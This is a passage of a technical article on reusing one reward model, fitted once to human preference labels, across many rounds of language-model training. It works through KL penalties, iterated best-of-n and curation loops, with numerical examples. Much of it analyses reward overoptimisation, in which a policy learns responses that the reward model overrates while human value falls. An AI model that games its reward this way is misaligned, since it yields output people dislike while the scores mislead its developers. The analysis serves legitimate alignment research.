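# Reusing one set of human preference labels over many rounds of language-model training

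## How a reward model trained once comes to label later rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. It is part of post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. People read pairs of answers and pick the better one in each. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on those predictions.

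Collecting human preference labels is the expensive part, so many developers do it once and reuse the resulting reward model over many rounds, while the language model it scores keeps changing. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B is a well-known case of heavy reuse. It remains an open question how closely the language model's behaviour still follows human judgement after several rounds (its human anchoring), and whether a new batch of human comparisons would restore what the reuse has lost.

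### From comparisons to a score

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the standard pipeline in three steps. First, developers train a pretrained model to imitate example answers, which gives them a starting policy. A "policy" is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over the responses it could give to a prompt. Second, they sample two responses to each prompt from that policy, and an annotator chooses one. Each choice is a human label. Third, they train the policy to produce responses that score highly under a reward model fitted to those labels.

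Suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Response A says to blot the stain and then apply salt, and response B says only to scrub it. The annotator picks A. To learn from this, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

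When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected). If the reward model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator also picks A and 1.31 when the annotator picks B.

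The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten points to every response's score would not change the result, so a score of 7 has no meaning on its own. The formula also assumes that each response has a single true score for everybody. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) object in *RLHF Deciphered* that this averages over annotators and can yield scores that match no individual's preferences.

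### What happens in a round

Once developers have trained a reward model, they no longer need an annotator for each response. In each round, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model labels them, and the policy updates on the labels. Some methods use the score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, while others use scores or verdicts to form preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses an online version of direct preference optimisation, in which the current policy writes two new responses to a prompt, a judge model ranks them, and the update makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In both kinds of method, the labels are synthetic because they come from a model. A reward model that stays unchanged through all the rounds is called frozen.

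Synthetic labels far outnumber human ones even in a single round. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early demonstration of the method, trained policies to continue a passage of fiction in a given style. The reward model learned from 5,000 human comparisons, each a choice among four continuations, and then scored 2 million responses during policy training, or 400 for every human comparison.

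### KL divergence and the reference policy

Each update moves the policy away from the one whose responses people judged. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For each possible response y, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the current policy π and under a comparison policy π_ref, then average over the responses that the current policy produces:

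KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a policy has only two possible answers to the carpet question, a short one and a long one. If the comparison policy gives each answer half the time and the current policy gives the long one 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. A real policy has too many possible responses to sum over, so the software samples responses from the current policy and averages the difference in log-probability between the two policies, as Lambert explains in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF.

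Best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one, gives a sense of scale. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) computes the method's KL divergence from the original policy as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 responses and about 10 for the best of 60,000. Figures from different training methods do not compare well, though. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement.

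KL divergence also serves as a brake. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policy on the reward model's score minus a penalty:

r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, β sets the strength of the penalty, and π_ref is the reference policy, which the policy is penalized for departing from. One of their reasons for using the penalty was to keep the policy within the range of responses where the reward model's scores are valid. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026, usually with the instruction-tuned starting model as the reference and sometimes with an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

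A penalty tied to the starting policy always pulls the model back towards the responses that people judged. If developers instead reset the reference to the previous round's model, the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. After ten rounds of small changes, its responses can be very different from any that annotators read.

### A kind of answer nobody judged

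In the carpet example, suppose the starting policy's answers had two to six steps, and annotators tended to prefer those with more steps because the shorter ones left something out. A reward model fitted to those choices can easily learn that more steps mean a better answer. After some rounds of training on that reward, the policy produces an answer with twenty-five steps, including two separate patch tests and advice on moving the furniture. Someone with a wet stain would hate it, but the reward model extends the old pattern and scores it very highly. No annotator compared an answer like this with a shorter one, so the labels contain no comparison that would correct the reward model.

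The reward model learned from one distribution of responses and now scores another, a problem called distribution shift. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate the same failure, and they mention seeing optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the reward model's score keeps rising while human ratings of the outputs fall.

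Collecting more labels has limited benefit because there are so many possible responses. Chaudhari and colleagues report that one common model family has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). At that size there are about 10^450 possible responses of 100 tokens. Any affordable set of labels covers a tiny fraction of them, and many different reward models can fit those labels perfectly but score all other responses differently. Ackermann and colleagues add that even unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses would not generally solve the problem. If the reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly, training finds the parameters that are most accurate on those responses, and these are usually not the most accurate parameters for a later policy's responses.

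### Once, periodically or continuously

The direct remedy is to ask people to label the new responses. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines the options for how often to do this.

If developers collect labels only once, all the labels are for responses from the starting policy. They fit the reward model to those labels, then optimise the policy against it. Asghari and colleagues call this offline RLHF. Under periodic collection, developers collect labels in instalments, each on responses from the latest policy, and after each instalment they refit the reward model to all the labels so far. Each instalment in their paper was 400 batches of 64 comparisons, or 25,600 labels. Under continuous collection, which the paper calls online RLHF, developers update both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64.

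Papers use the term "online" differently, which can mislead anyone comparing results. Ziegler and colleagues called their scheme "online", but they retrained the reward model at intervals, 19 times after the initial fit, which is closer to periodic collection by the DeepMind definitions. Below, a "refresh" means collecting new human labels on the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model with them, whatever the interval.

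*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a trade-off in how often to refresh the reward model. Refreshing it too often wastes some of the information in the labels, while refreshing it too rarely lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production systems rarely run the pipeline as a single pass and keep updating their preference data and reward models. That is probably right, but the new preference data can be synthetic, so a team could add labels every week for a year without collecting any more from humans.

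### Three measures of dilution

People who worry that reuse "dilutes" the human signal may have any of three quantities in mind.

The simplest measure is the human share, meaning human labels as a fraction of all preference data. If a team has 10,000 human pairs and adds 100,000 synthetic pairs in each round, its human share is 9.1% after one round, 4.8% after two and 3.2% after three. These figures depend only on the number of pairs, not on the quality of the reward model.

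The human share of the labels is 3.2% however accurate the reward model is on current outputs. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy as the proportion of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true preference. The result depends on which pairs are used, so a figure from an old benchmark can mislead when the current policy's responses look different. With 95% agreement, 285,000 of the team's 300,000 synthetic labels match what people would have said, which in effect gives the team many times more human labels than it bought. At 60% agreement, 120,000 of the synthetic labels are wrong, twelve times the number of human labels the team ever bought. Agreement could fall below half if the policy has drifted towards answers like the twenty-five-step carpet guide.

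Ziegler and colleagues' style experiment shows that a low share of human labels can matter little. With one human comparison for every 400 scored responses, people still preferred the trained policy's text to the original model's 86% of the time. The experiment covered a narrow task and a single round, so it is weak evidence about the tenth round of training a general assistant.

Disagreement between people also limits how accurate a reward model can be. When the same researchers compared their own choices among four options, they agreed about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. For *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had two annotators label 50 pairs per task. The annotators agreed 80% of the time on helpfulness but only 60% on summaries. A reward model that matches individual human choices 70% of the time may therefore be poor on one task and about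 as good as a second person on another.

The remaining quantity is the score gap, the difference between how good the outputs are according to the reward model and how good people find them. Win rates put both on a common scale. If the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the scores, predicts that the new policy will beat the old one in 90% of comparisons, and people prefer it in 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points.

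Accuracy and the score gap can diverge because accuracy measures only which of two responses scores higher, not by how much. Suppose a reward model ranks 98 of every 100 current pairs correctly but greatly overrates one rare kind of answer. Training then pushes the policy toward that kind of answer, which may no longer be rare within a round or two. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for a related discrepancy, between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it.

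Raychev and colleagues trained two kinds of judge model for creative writing, one that reasons in text before its verdict and one that gives only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every model size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak, as rated by a larger model. In one pairing, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 rating points and fell to 501 by step 460, while the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference. Accuracy was measured on stories that people wrote, and it is unknown how accurately either judge ranked the policies' own later stories. Separately, Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward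 model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce.

The human share is the easiest of the three to report and the least informative. The other two require people to judge the current policy's outputs, which reuse is meant to avoid. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* notes that overoptimisation is hard to detect during training without labelled examples from the region the policy is exploring, and suggests monitoring KL divergence or the disagreement among several reward models instead. A team that never collects new labels may therefore not know whether it needs them.

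### Why teams reuse old labels

The obvious reason is that synthetic labels cost much less than human ones. Banerjee and colleagues estimate about $1.30 for a human-labelled pair and about one cent for a synthetic helpfulness pair, or nearer two cents for summaries. At the one-cent price, the 300,000 synthetic pairs in the example cost about $3,000, while the 10,000 human pairs cost $13,000. Having people label all 300,000 would cost $390,000. The human figure is rough because it comes from dividing one project's crowdworker bill by the size of its dataset, and it covers only labour. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the report on a large reward-model project, puts the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

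Time may be the tighter constraint. The Skywork team, with fewer than 20 annotators, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labelled pairs a week over about nine months. At that pace, 10,000 pairs take about a month and 300,000 take two to three years. Teams with bigger budgets can hire more annotators, but this involves contracts. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a typical smaller purchase of about $500,000, which a vendor delivers in weekly batches over six weeks. Much of the early data is used for calibration, and buyers discard more of it for poor quality. They also have to book slots for mathematics and programming weeks ahead. A policy can change a great deal in that time, so the new labels may be for outputs from a model the team has already replaced. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) calls repeated labelling of current outputs "often intractable for human annotators".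 Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model instead of human data.

Synthetic labels also seem to work, at least at first. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, a few hundred dollars of synthetic data produced most of the available improvement. Human data on helpfulness caught up only at a cost of $13,000, and only for two of the three models tested. However, a judge model decided these comparisons, and the synthetic gains soon levelled off. A rule of thumb from the publisher Manning helps explain the pattern: human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. Noise averages out as the data grow, but a bias shared by every synthetic label remains, and further rounds repeat it. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data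 as a competitive advantage, and this shared bias may be part of the reason.

### Models in place of people

Researchers face the same costs. Tracking how human opinion of a policy changes over training would take thousands of judgements at each of many points, for every variant of the experiment. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a model in place of human annotators. Their gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimised policies against the small models, and checked the results with the gold model. The difference in size imitates the real situation, in which a reward model approximates something more complicated than itself. Scoring a response with the gold model costs almost nothing, so the gap between its scores and a small model's can be measured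 throughout training.

Gao and colleagues stress that the setup misses any mismatch between the labels and what people want, as when an annotator picks an answer that only looks correct. Their gold model also always preferred the response with the higher score, whereas human annotators often contradict one another. Asghari and colleagues addressed this inconsistency by sampling each simulated choice, with Bradley–Terry probabilities, from a large model trained on real human feedback.

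A gold model is itself a reward model trained on a limited set of responses. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs on Reddit users' votes on stories, and it matched 79% of the vote-based rankings held out from training. They note that this does not show it can reliably judge what a policy writes after long optimisation. If the gold model and the smaller one overrate the same strange answers, the simulation will not reveal a problem that people would notice.

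The stand-in also stays fixed. Annotators hired a year later are different people, probably with different instructions, and they may have higher standards because they are used to better answers. In a simulation, the same function produces both the original and the new labels, so a refresh can only bring the policy back towards the original preferences. With real people, a refresh might also move the policy towards new preferences.

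## Theory: what repeated training against one fixed reward model converges to

If the reward model never changes and each round of training finds the best possible policy, algebra gives an exact formula for the policy after any number of rounds. The result depends mostly on which model the KL penalty uses as its reference.

### The best policy for one round

Take a single prompt. Training looks for the policy π with the highest average score after the penalty:

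Σ π(y) · r(y) − b · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here b is the penalty strength, the β of the earlier formula. Both terms are sums over responses weighted by π(y), so they combine into one:

b · Σ π(y) · ln( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/b) / π(y) )

The product π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/b) is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z, fixes that:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/b) / Z

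The objective then becomes b · ln Z − b · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same steps in full, though the result is much older.

The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/b) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If one response scores a point higher than another, this multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 2.7 when b = 1 and by about 22,000 when b = 0.1.

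In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the score as the evidence. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response. They add that this would be undesirable even with a perfect reward model, because people want a language model to be able to give more than one answer.

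### Which model the penalty refers to

If the developers run a second round with the same reward model and the same reference policy, the objective stays the same, and so does its optimal policy, π*. In practice, a second round may bring the policy closer to π* if the first stopped short, but no number of rounds can improve on π* under that objective.

Now suppose they reset the reference to the latest policy after each round. The first round gives π_1 ∝ π_0 · exp(r/b), where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". The second starts from π_1 and multiplies by exp(r/b) again, which gives π_0 · exp(2r/b). After k rounds,

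π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(k · r(y)/b)

Training for k rounds with penalty b produces exactly the same policy as training for one round with penalty b/k. For example, ten rounds at b = 1 produce the same policy as one round at b = 0.1.

If each score is the value people would give the response plus an error, r = h + e, then the policy after k rounds is the starting policy times exp(k·h/b) times exp(k·e/b). Repeated training therefore amplifies the human part of the score and the error at the same rate. If the reward model overrates one kind of answer by half a point, at b = 1 that error alone multiplies the answer's odds by 1.6 after one round and by 148 after ten.

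If the scores of the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, k rounds raise the average score by kσ²/b and move the policy to a KL divergence of k²σ²/(2b²) nats from the start. Ten rounds therefore produce ten times the score gain of one round and a hundred times the KL divergence, so the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. Bai and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in real RLHF runs in 2022, and Korbak and colleagues list it as something their Bayesian account had yet to explain. Real scores are not exactly normal, so the match is only suggestive.

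Developers can also use a blend of the starting policy and the latest one as the reference. If the blend is a weighted average of log-probabilities with weight w on the starting policy, the total multiplier on r/b approaches 1/w instead of growing without limit. A 10% weight on the starting policy caps the drift at the equivalent of ten full-reset rounds, and a 20% weight caps it at five.

### An error the first labels miss

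A small example shows why the number of rounds matters. A policy initially gives response A 60% of the time, B 39.9% and C 0.1%. People value A at 1, B at 1.5 and C at 0. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a 2, because its training data contained hardly any C responses. The penalty strength is 1, and the latest policy becomes the reference after each round.

| Round | A | B | C | Mean score | Mean human value | Pairs ranked correctly | C among 2,000 samples |
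|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 99.6% | 2 |
| 1 | 47.6% | 52.2% | 0.2% | 1.26 | 1.26 | 99.1% | 4 |
| 5 | 10.7% | 86.7% | 2.6% | 1.46 | 1.41 | 78% | 53 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 72.4% | 26.9% | 1.63 | 1.09 | 3% | 538 |
| 15 | under 0.1% | 18.1% | 81.9% | 1.91 | 0.27 | under 0.1% | 1,638 |

The score rises throughout. Human value peaks at round 5, is below its starting level by round 10, and then collapses. The ranking column counts only pairs of different responses drawn from the current policy. The reward model is the same in every row, but its accuracy on those pairs falls from nearly perfect to nearly zero because the policy produces different pairs as it changes. With a fixed reference, the policy would have stayed as it was at round 1, with a small gain and almost no harm.

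Human value stops rising while accuracy is still 78%, because each round changes human value in proportion to its covariance with the score among the current policy's responses. Another round helps as long as higher-scoring responses are, on average, the ones people value more. By round 5, the reward model still ranks most pairs correctly, but its error on each C response is so large that these errors cancel the benefit of correctly ranking B above A. The correlation between score and human value falls from 0.97 at the start to 0.06 by round 5 and −0.97 by round 10.

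The covariance rule also implies that if the errors were independent of human value among the starting policy's responses, they would remain so in every later round. They would waste some of the optimisation, but human value would never fall. Errors that favour bad responses, however, can lower human value.

The first batch of labels might well have missed the problem. If annotators compared 1,000 pairs, they would see 2,000 responses, of which about two would be C, and there is a 14% chance that they would see none. Even two examples give a reward model little to learn from, especially if an annotator makes a mistake on one of them. A batch of the same size collected after round 5 would contain about 53. Labels collected later are more informative about the reward model's errors because training has by then made the policy produce many of the responses that the reward model overrates.

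But people like the outputs best at round 5, so a team that watches only the average human rating has little reason to pay for labels then. If it pays for them anyway and the retrained reward model scores C correctly, one more round reduces C to 0.6% and raises human value to 1.46. If the correction comes after round 15 instead, it takes four rounds to reduce C to about 1%.

### Keeping the best of n

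Some pipelines use best-of-n sampling instead of this form of KL penalty, and train the policy in each round to imitate the winning responses. This method has an even simpler formula.

Let F(y) be the probability that a random response from the policy scores no higher than y. The best of n responses scores no higher than y only if all n do, which has probability F(y)^n. After a second round the probability is (F(y)^n)^n, or F(y)^(n²), and after k rounds it is F(y) to the power n^k. So k rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-n^k, as Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, observe. Five rounds of best-of-four are equivalent to picking the best of 1,024 responses, and ten rounds to picking the best of about a million. Putting n^k into the earlier formula for the KL divergence gives

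k · ln n − 1 + n^(−k)

With n = 4, that is 5.9 nats after five rounds and 12.9 after ten. Each extra round adds about 1.4 nats and requires only four samples per prompt. Eight rounds exceed the best-of-60,000 that Gao and colleagues considered, which nobody would run directly for every prompt in a training set.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL formula is only an upper bound. The formula is accurate when the n samples are very unlikely to include the same response twice. If a policy has just two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with n. This gap matters over repeated rounds because n^k soon becomes enormous. If the top-scoring response has a starting probability of one in a million, the policy can move at most 13.8 nats, and the formula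 exceeds that by round 11 of best-of-four. A team that uses the formula to track drift would therefore overstate it in late rounds.

Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the repeated method with single runs on a summarisation task. The single runs, with n of 4, 8 and 16, levelled off, sooner for smaller n. The repeated runs, with n of 2 and 4, kept gaining and had about the same score at any given KL divergence, as expected from the algebra. But the scores came from the same reward model that the training optimised, so they can't show whether the summaries kept getting better. Sessa and colleagues also warn that too large an n eventually overoptimises the reward, and repeating the method with a small n has the effect of using a large one.

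Sessa and colleagues also conjecture that best-of-n resists overoptimisation better than standard RLHF, because it uses only the ranking of responses and not the gaps between their scores. This helps when the reward model gives far too high a score to a response it would have ranked first anyway. It doesn't help with response C, because the reward model ranks C wrongly. In the example, human value under repeated best-of-four peaks at 1.48 after two rounds and falls to 0.54 after five.

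*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows that, if nothing pulls the policy back toward its starting point, the process converges to a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time when the reward model decides the winner. Such a policy produces only top-scoring responses. If each round blends in some of the original reference policy, again by averaging log-probabilities, the limit keeps a KL penalty and stays closer to the start. A single round of imitation can't reach either limit. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that it makes the policy only as good as best-of-n from the starting policy, which is why developers repeat it.

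### When people do the choosing every time

The trouble can arise even when people are not replaced with a model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop in which people make every choice. Its motivating case is image generators such as Midjourney, which offer users four pictures for each request. Users pick a favourite, the favourites end up in public datasets, and the next generator trains on them.

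In the mathematical version, the model produces K candidates and a person picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), the Bradley–Terry rule extended to more than two options. The next model trains only on the picks. As K grows, the effect of each round approaches multiplying every probability by exp(r) and rescaling. So t rounds of curation are equivalent to one round of RLHF with a penalty strength of 1/t, although nobody fits a reward model. A small K slows the process, because no response can become more than K times as likely in one round.

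Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The model therefore improves fastest when its outputs differ most in reward, and this variety shrinks as training continues. In the limit, the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward, with the same relative frequencies they had in the starting model.

So even perfect human judgement in every round doesn't keep a policy varied. It removes the errors of a frozen reward model, but repeated selection under any fixed preference still narrows the outputs. (*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead models people whose tastes change along with the outputs.) New human labels can therefore help when a late-round policy's outputs are bad in a way the reward model misses, but they do little when the outputs are good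 and all alike.

The same researchers tested the theory on small colour images of ten kinds of object. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, using a fixed image classifier in place of people. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up making aeroplanes. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the object. That rule itself favours no kind of object, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, and the mix of objects grew more and more uneven. A frozen reward model could have many such unintended biases.

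### Mixing the original data back in

One safeguard is to include some of the original data in every round. In the third image experiment, each training set was two thirds real images and one third selected synthetic ones. The mix of objects stayed roughly even, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the model stays near its starting point, but their proof requires the original data to make up more than (K − 1)/K of the total, where K is the number of candidates people choose from. That is over half for two candidates and over three quarters for four. With four candidates and 80% original data, their bound on the KL divergence is 1.4 nats for any number of rounds.

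Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, proved that the process converges, which the earlier work had not shown. Their proof uses the same condition and holds even when people's choices are noisy and vary from person to person. If a is the share of original data and K is the number of candidates, each round multiplies the distance to the final distribution by at most K(1 − a). With four candidates and a = 0.8, this factor is 0.8, so at most 11% of the distance remains after ten rounds. Whether the process always converges with a smaller share of original data is an open question.

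For an unlimited number of candidates, which matches the exact KL-penalised update with b = 1, Zhao and colleagues found the limit explicitly. Almost any positive share of original data is then enough for convergence. The limit is

p(y) = a · p_0(y) / (1 − (1 − a) · exp(r(y)) / m)

where m is the average of exp(r) under the limit itself. Convergence sounds reassuring, but the three-response example shows how little it can mean. With 10% original data in every round, the policy settles at 80% C and a human value of 0.25. With half original data, C settles at 3.4% and human value at 1.21, which is hardly better than not training at all.

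Mixing in 10% old data limits drift far less than putting a 10% weight on the starting policy in the KL reference. That weight stops the drift at the equivalent of round 10, where C has a 27% share. The old data guarantee that A and B never disappear, but they don't reduce C's advantage within the other 90%, so C keeps growing until it makes up so much of the output that its score is no longer much above average. The weight in the reference does reduce that advantage. The two methods are easy to confuse because people describe both as "mixing in the reference".

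Experiments with deliberately bad selection are consistent with this. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes image generators retrained on a mix of real images and maliciously chosen outputs. The real images pulled the outputs towards the real distribution, but a limited number of them was not enough to defend against the malicious selection.

Mixing does have one clear benefit, stability. Zhao and colleagues show that without original data, small changes to the reward can change the limit completely. In the example, the policy would converge to B, which people like best, if C scored 1.49, but to C, which they like least, if C scored 1.51. Two reward models trained on slightly different samples of labels could differ by that much. With enough original data in the mix, a small change in the reward changes the result only slightly.

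### A judge whose knowledge takes over

Unlike the results above, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the policy as starting out uninformed and learning from its judge. Its setting is simple enough for exact proofs.

Their model is a linear regression, y = x·θ + noise, in which the true coefficients θ are unknown. The first estimate of θ comes from a small set of real data. In each round, the current estimate is used to generate synthetic data points, a judge accepts or rejects each one, and a new estimate is fitted to the accepted points alone. The judge has its own coefficients, θ_c, which the researchers call its knowledge centre, and it accepts a point if y is close enough to the value θ_c predicts. It outputs only a yes or a no, never θ_c itself. The distance between θ_c and the true θ is the judge's bias.

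Their main result, Theorem 4.1, bounds the distance between the estimate after k rounds and the judge's centre:

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + pσ² · Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / n_j

The sum runs over the rounds j from 0 to k − 1, p is the number of coefficients, σ is the size of the noise, n_j is the number of accepted points for each coefficient, and the contraction factor ρ lies between 0 and 1. The second term is sampling noise, which vanishes if the number of accepted points keeps growing. This leaves only the first term, so the estimate converges to the judge's opinion, even if that opinion is wrong.

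Suppose the true value of a single coefficient is 100, the first estimate is 90 and the judge's centre is 103. Suppose also that ρ is 0.8 and each round closes exactly a fifth of the gap to the centre. The estimate rises to 92.6 after one round, 97.7 after four and 100.3 after seven. It then moves past the true value, reaches about 102.9 by round 20 and stays near 103. Someone who knew the true value would stop at round 7, but the loop provides no information that would identify that round.

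Yi and colleagues distinguish three cases. With an unbiased judge, the estimate converges to the truth. With a mildly biased judge, such as the one at 103, early rounds improve the estimate and later rounds level off or undo part of the gain, though the final estimate may still be closer to the truth than the first. With a strongly biased judge, such as one at 115, the estimate ends up further from the truth than it began. They consider the mildly biased case the most realistic. It shows the same rise and fall as human value in the three-response example.

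The factor ρ is the variance of the noise that passes the judge's filter, as a fraction of the original variance, when the model already agrees with the judge. A stricter judge has a smaller ρ, so the model converges faster, but to the same point. Convergence can be fast even with a lenient judge. A judge with ρ = 0.8 accepts everything within about 2.1 standard deviations of its prediction and, once the model agrees with it, rejects only about 4% of points. If the judge accepts only points within one standard deviation, ρ is 0.29, and three rounds close more than 97% of the gap between the model and the judge.

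In this theory, the judge's influence grows with every round, even though the training data contain no original points after the start. With ρ at 0.8, the first estimate's weight in the current one falls to 33% after five rounds, 11% after ten and 1% after twenty, and the judge's opinion makes up the rest. If the judge is a reward model fitted to human labels, training on its synthetic labels strengthens the influence of the human ones rather than diluting it, and also strengthens the influence of every mistake the reward model made in learning from them. The policy gradually loses the behaviour it got from other sources, such as pretraining and example answers, some of which may have been better than the judge's opinion.

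Yi and colleagues also ran two experiments on real data. In the first, they trained a small image generator on 500 real images of handwritten digits and a judge on up to 60,000. In each of 40 rounds, the judge picked the most realistic 10% of the generated images for each digit, and the generator retrained on those. Without the judge, the images degenerated. With the strongest judge, a standard measure of their distance from real images fell to 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. With weaker judges, the images stopped improving early or got worse. When the generator started with all 60,000 images, even the strongest judge only kept the images from degenerating and didn't improve them, presumably because it had no further information to add.

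A second measure of the same kind of generator tracks how well the model accounts for real test images, including untypical ones. Unlike the first, this measure improved for 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending at about 111, compared with 92.12 for a generator trained on all the real data (lower is better). Meanwhile, the pictures continued to look sharper. The judge rewarded realism and could not detect that unusual digits were disappearing. This is probably the closest of these experiments to overoptimisation, since the quality the judge measures improves while one it can't measure declines.

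The news-summary experiment is weaker evidence for reward models than it looks. A language model with 135 million parameters wrote summaries of news articles, and the researchers kept the top 12.5% and retrained the model on them, repeating this 15 times. Quality rose and then stabilised, while a model retrained on unfiltered summaries made no real progress. But the filter scored each summary by its word overlap with a human-written summary of the same article, so every round of selection used original human data. A frozen reward model has no such reference and must estimate quality from its earlier training.

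### Where language models break the assumptions

The most important assumption in Yi and colleagues' theory is that the truth lies within a fixed distance of the judge's centre, so the final estimate can't be further off than that. Nothing guarantees this for a reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses. Its errors may be small on familiar responses and huge on unfamiliar ones, such as response C. The theory doesn't predict how these errors grow, so finding out requires measured overoptimisation curves.

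Their judge also rejects values that are too low as well as too high. Many learned preferences have a limit on only one side, such as the preference for more steps in the carpet example. The appendix to Yi and colleagues' paper covers this case in one dimension, where the estimate doesn't converge but drifts away from the limit indefinitely. A twenty-five-step answer to a question about a wine stain would then grow to fifty steps, and keep growing, with more rounds of training.

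All the exact formulas assume that each round finds the best policy. Real training takes a limited number of steps on sampled responses, and Korbak and colleagues note that the ideal policy may be one that no language model of the given design can represent. Ten real rounds will usually move a policy less than ten ideal ones. The formulas can also underestimate how far a policy moves, because they treat each response as separate. Suppose a bad response starts with a probability of one in a trillion and outscores its rival by half a point in each round, with b = 1. Under the formula, it needs about 55 rounds to become as likely as its rival. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all its responses, so learning to write slightly longer answers also makes it more likely to write very long ones, including many it has never sampled. It may therefore reach the reward model's blind spots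 much sooner than the formula predicts.

The limits also don't describe anything a developer would see. There are so many possible responses that the one with the highest score is almost certainly some strange string that the policy would take a very long time to find. The path over the first five or twenty rounds is what matters, and there the theory predicts the direction of change more reliably than its size.

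Yi and colleagues concede a more basic problem, which is that a single true model may not exist for natural language. They measure success by the distance to one true set of coefficients, but two good answers to the same question can differ in almost every word. The three-response example avoids this problem by giving each response a human value, but this assumes that everyone agrees on the values and that they stay the same for fifteen rounds.

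## Simulations with labels collected once: how far a policy can move

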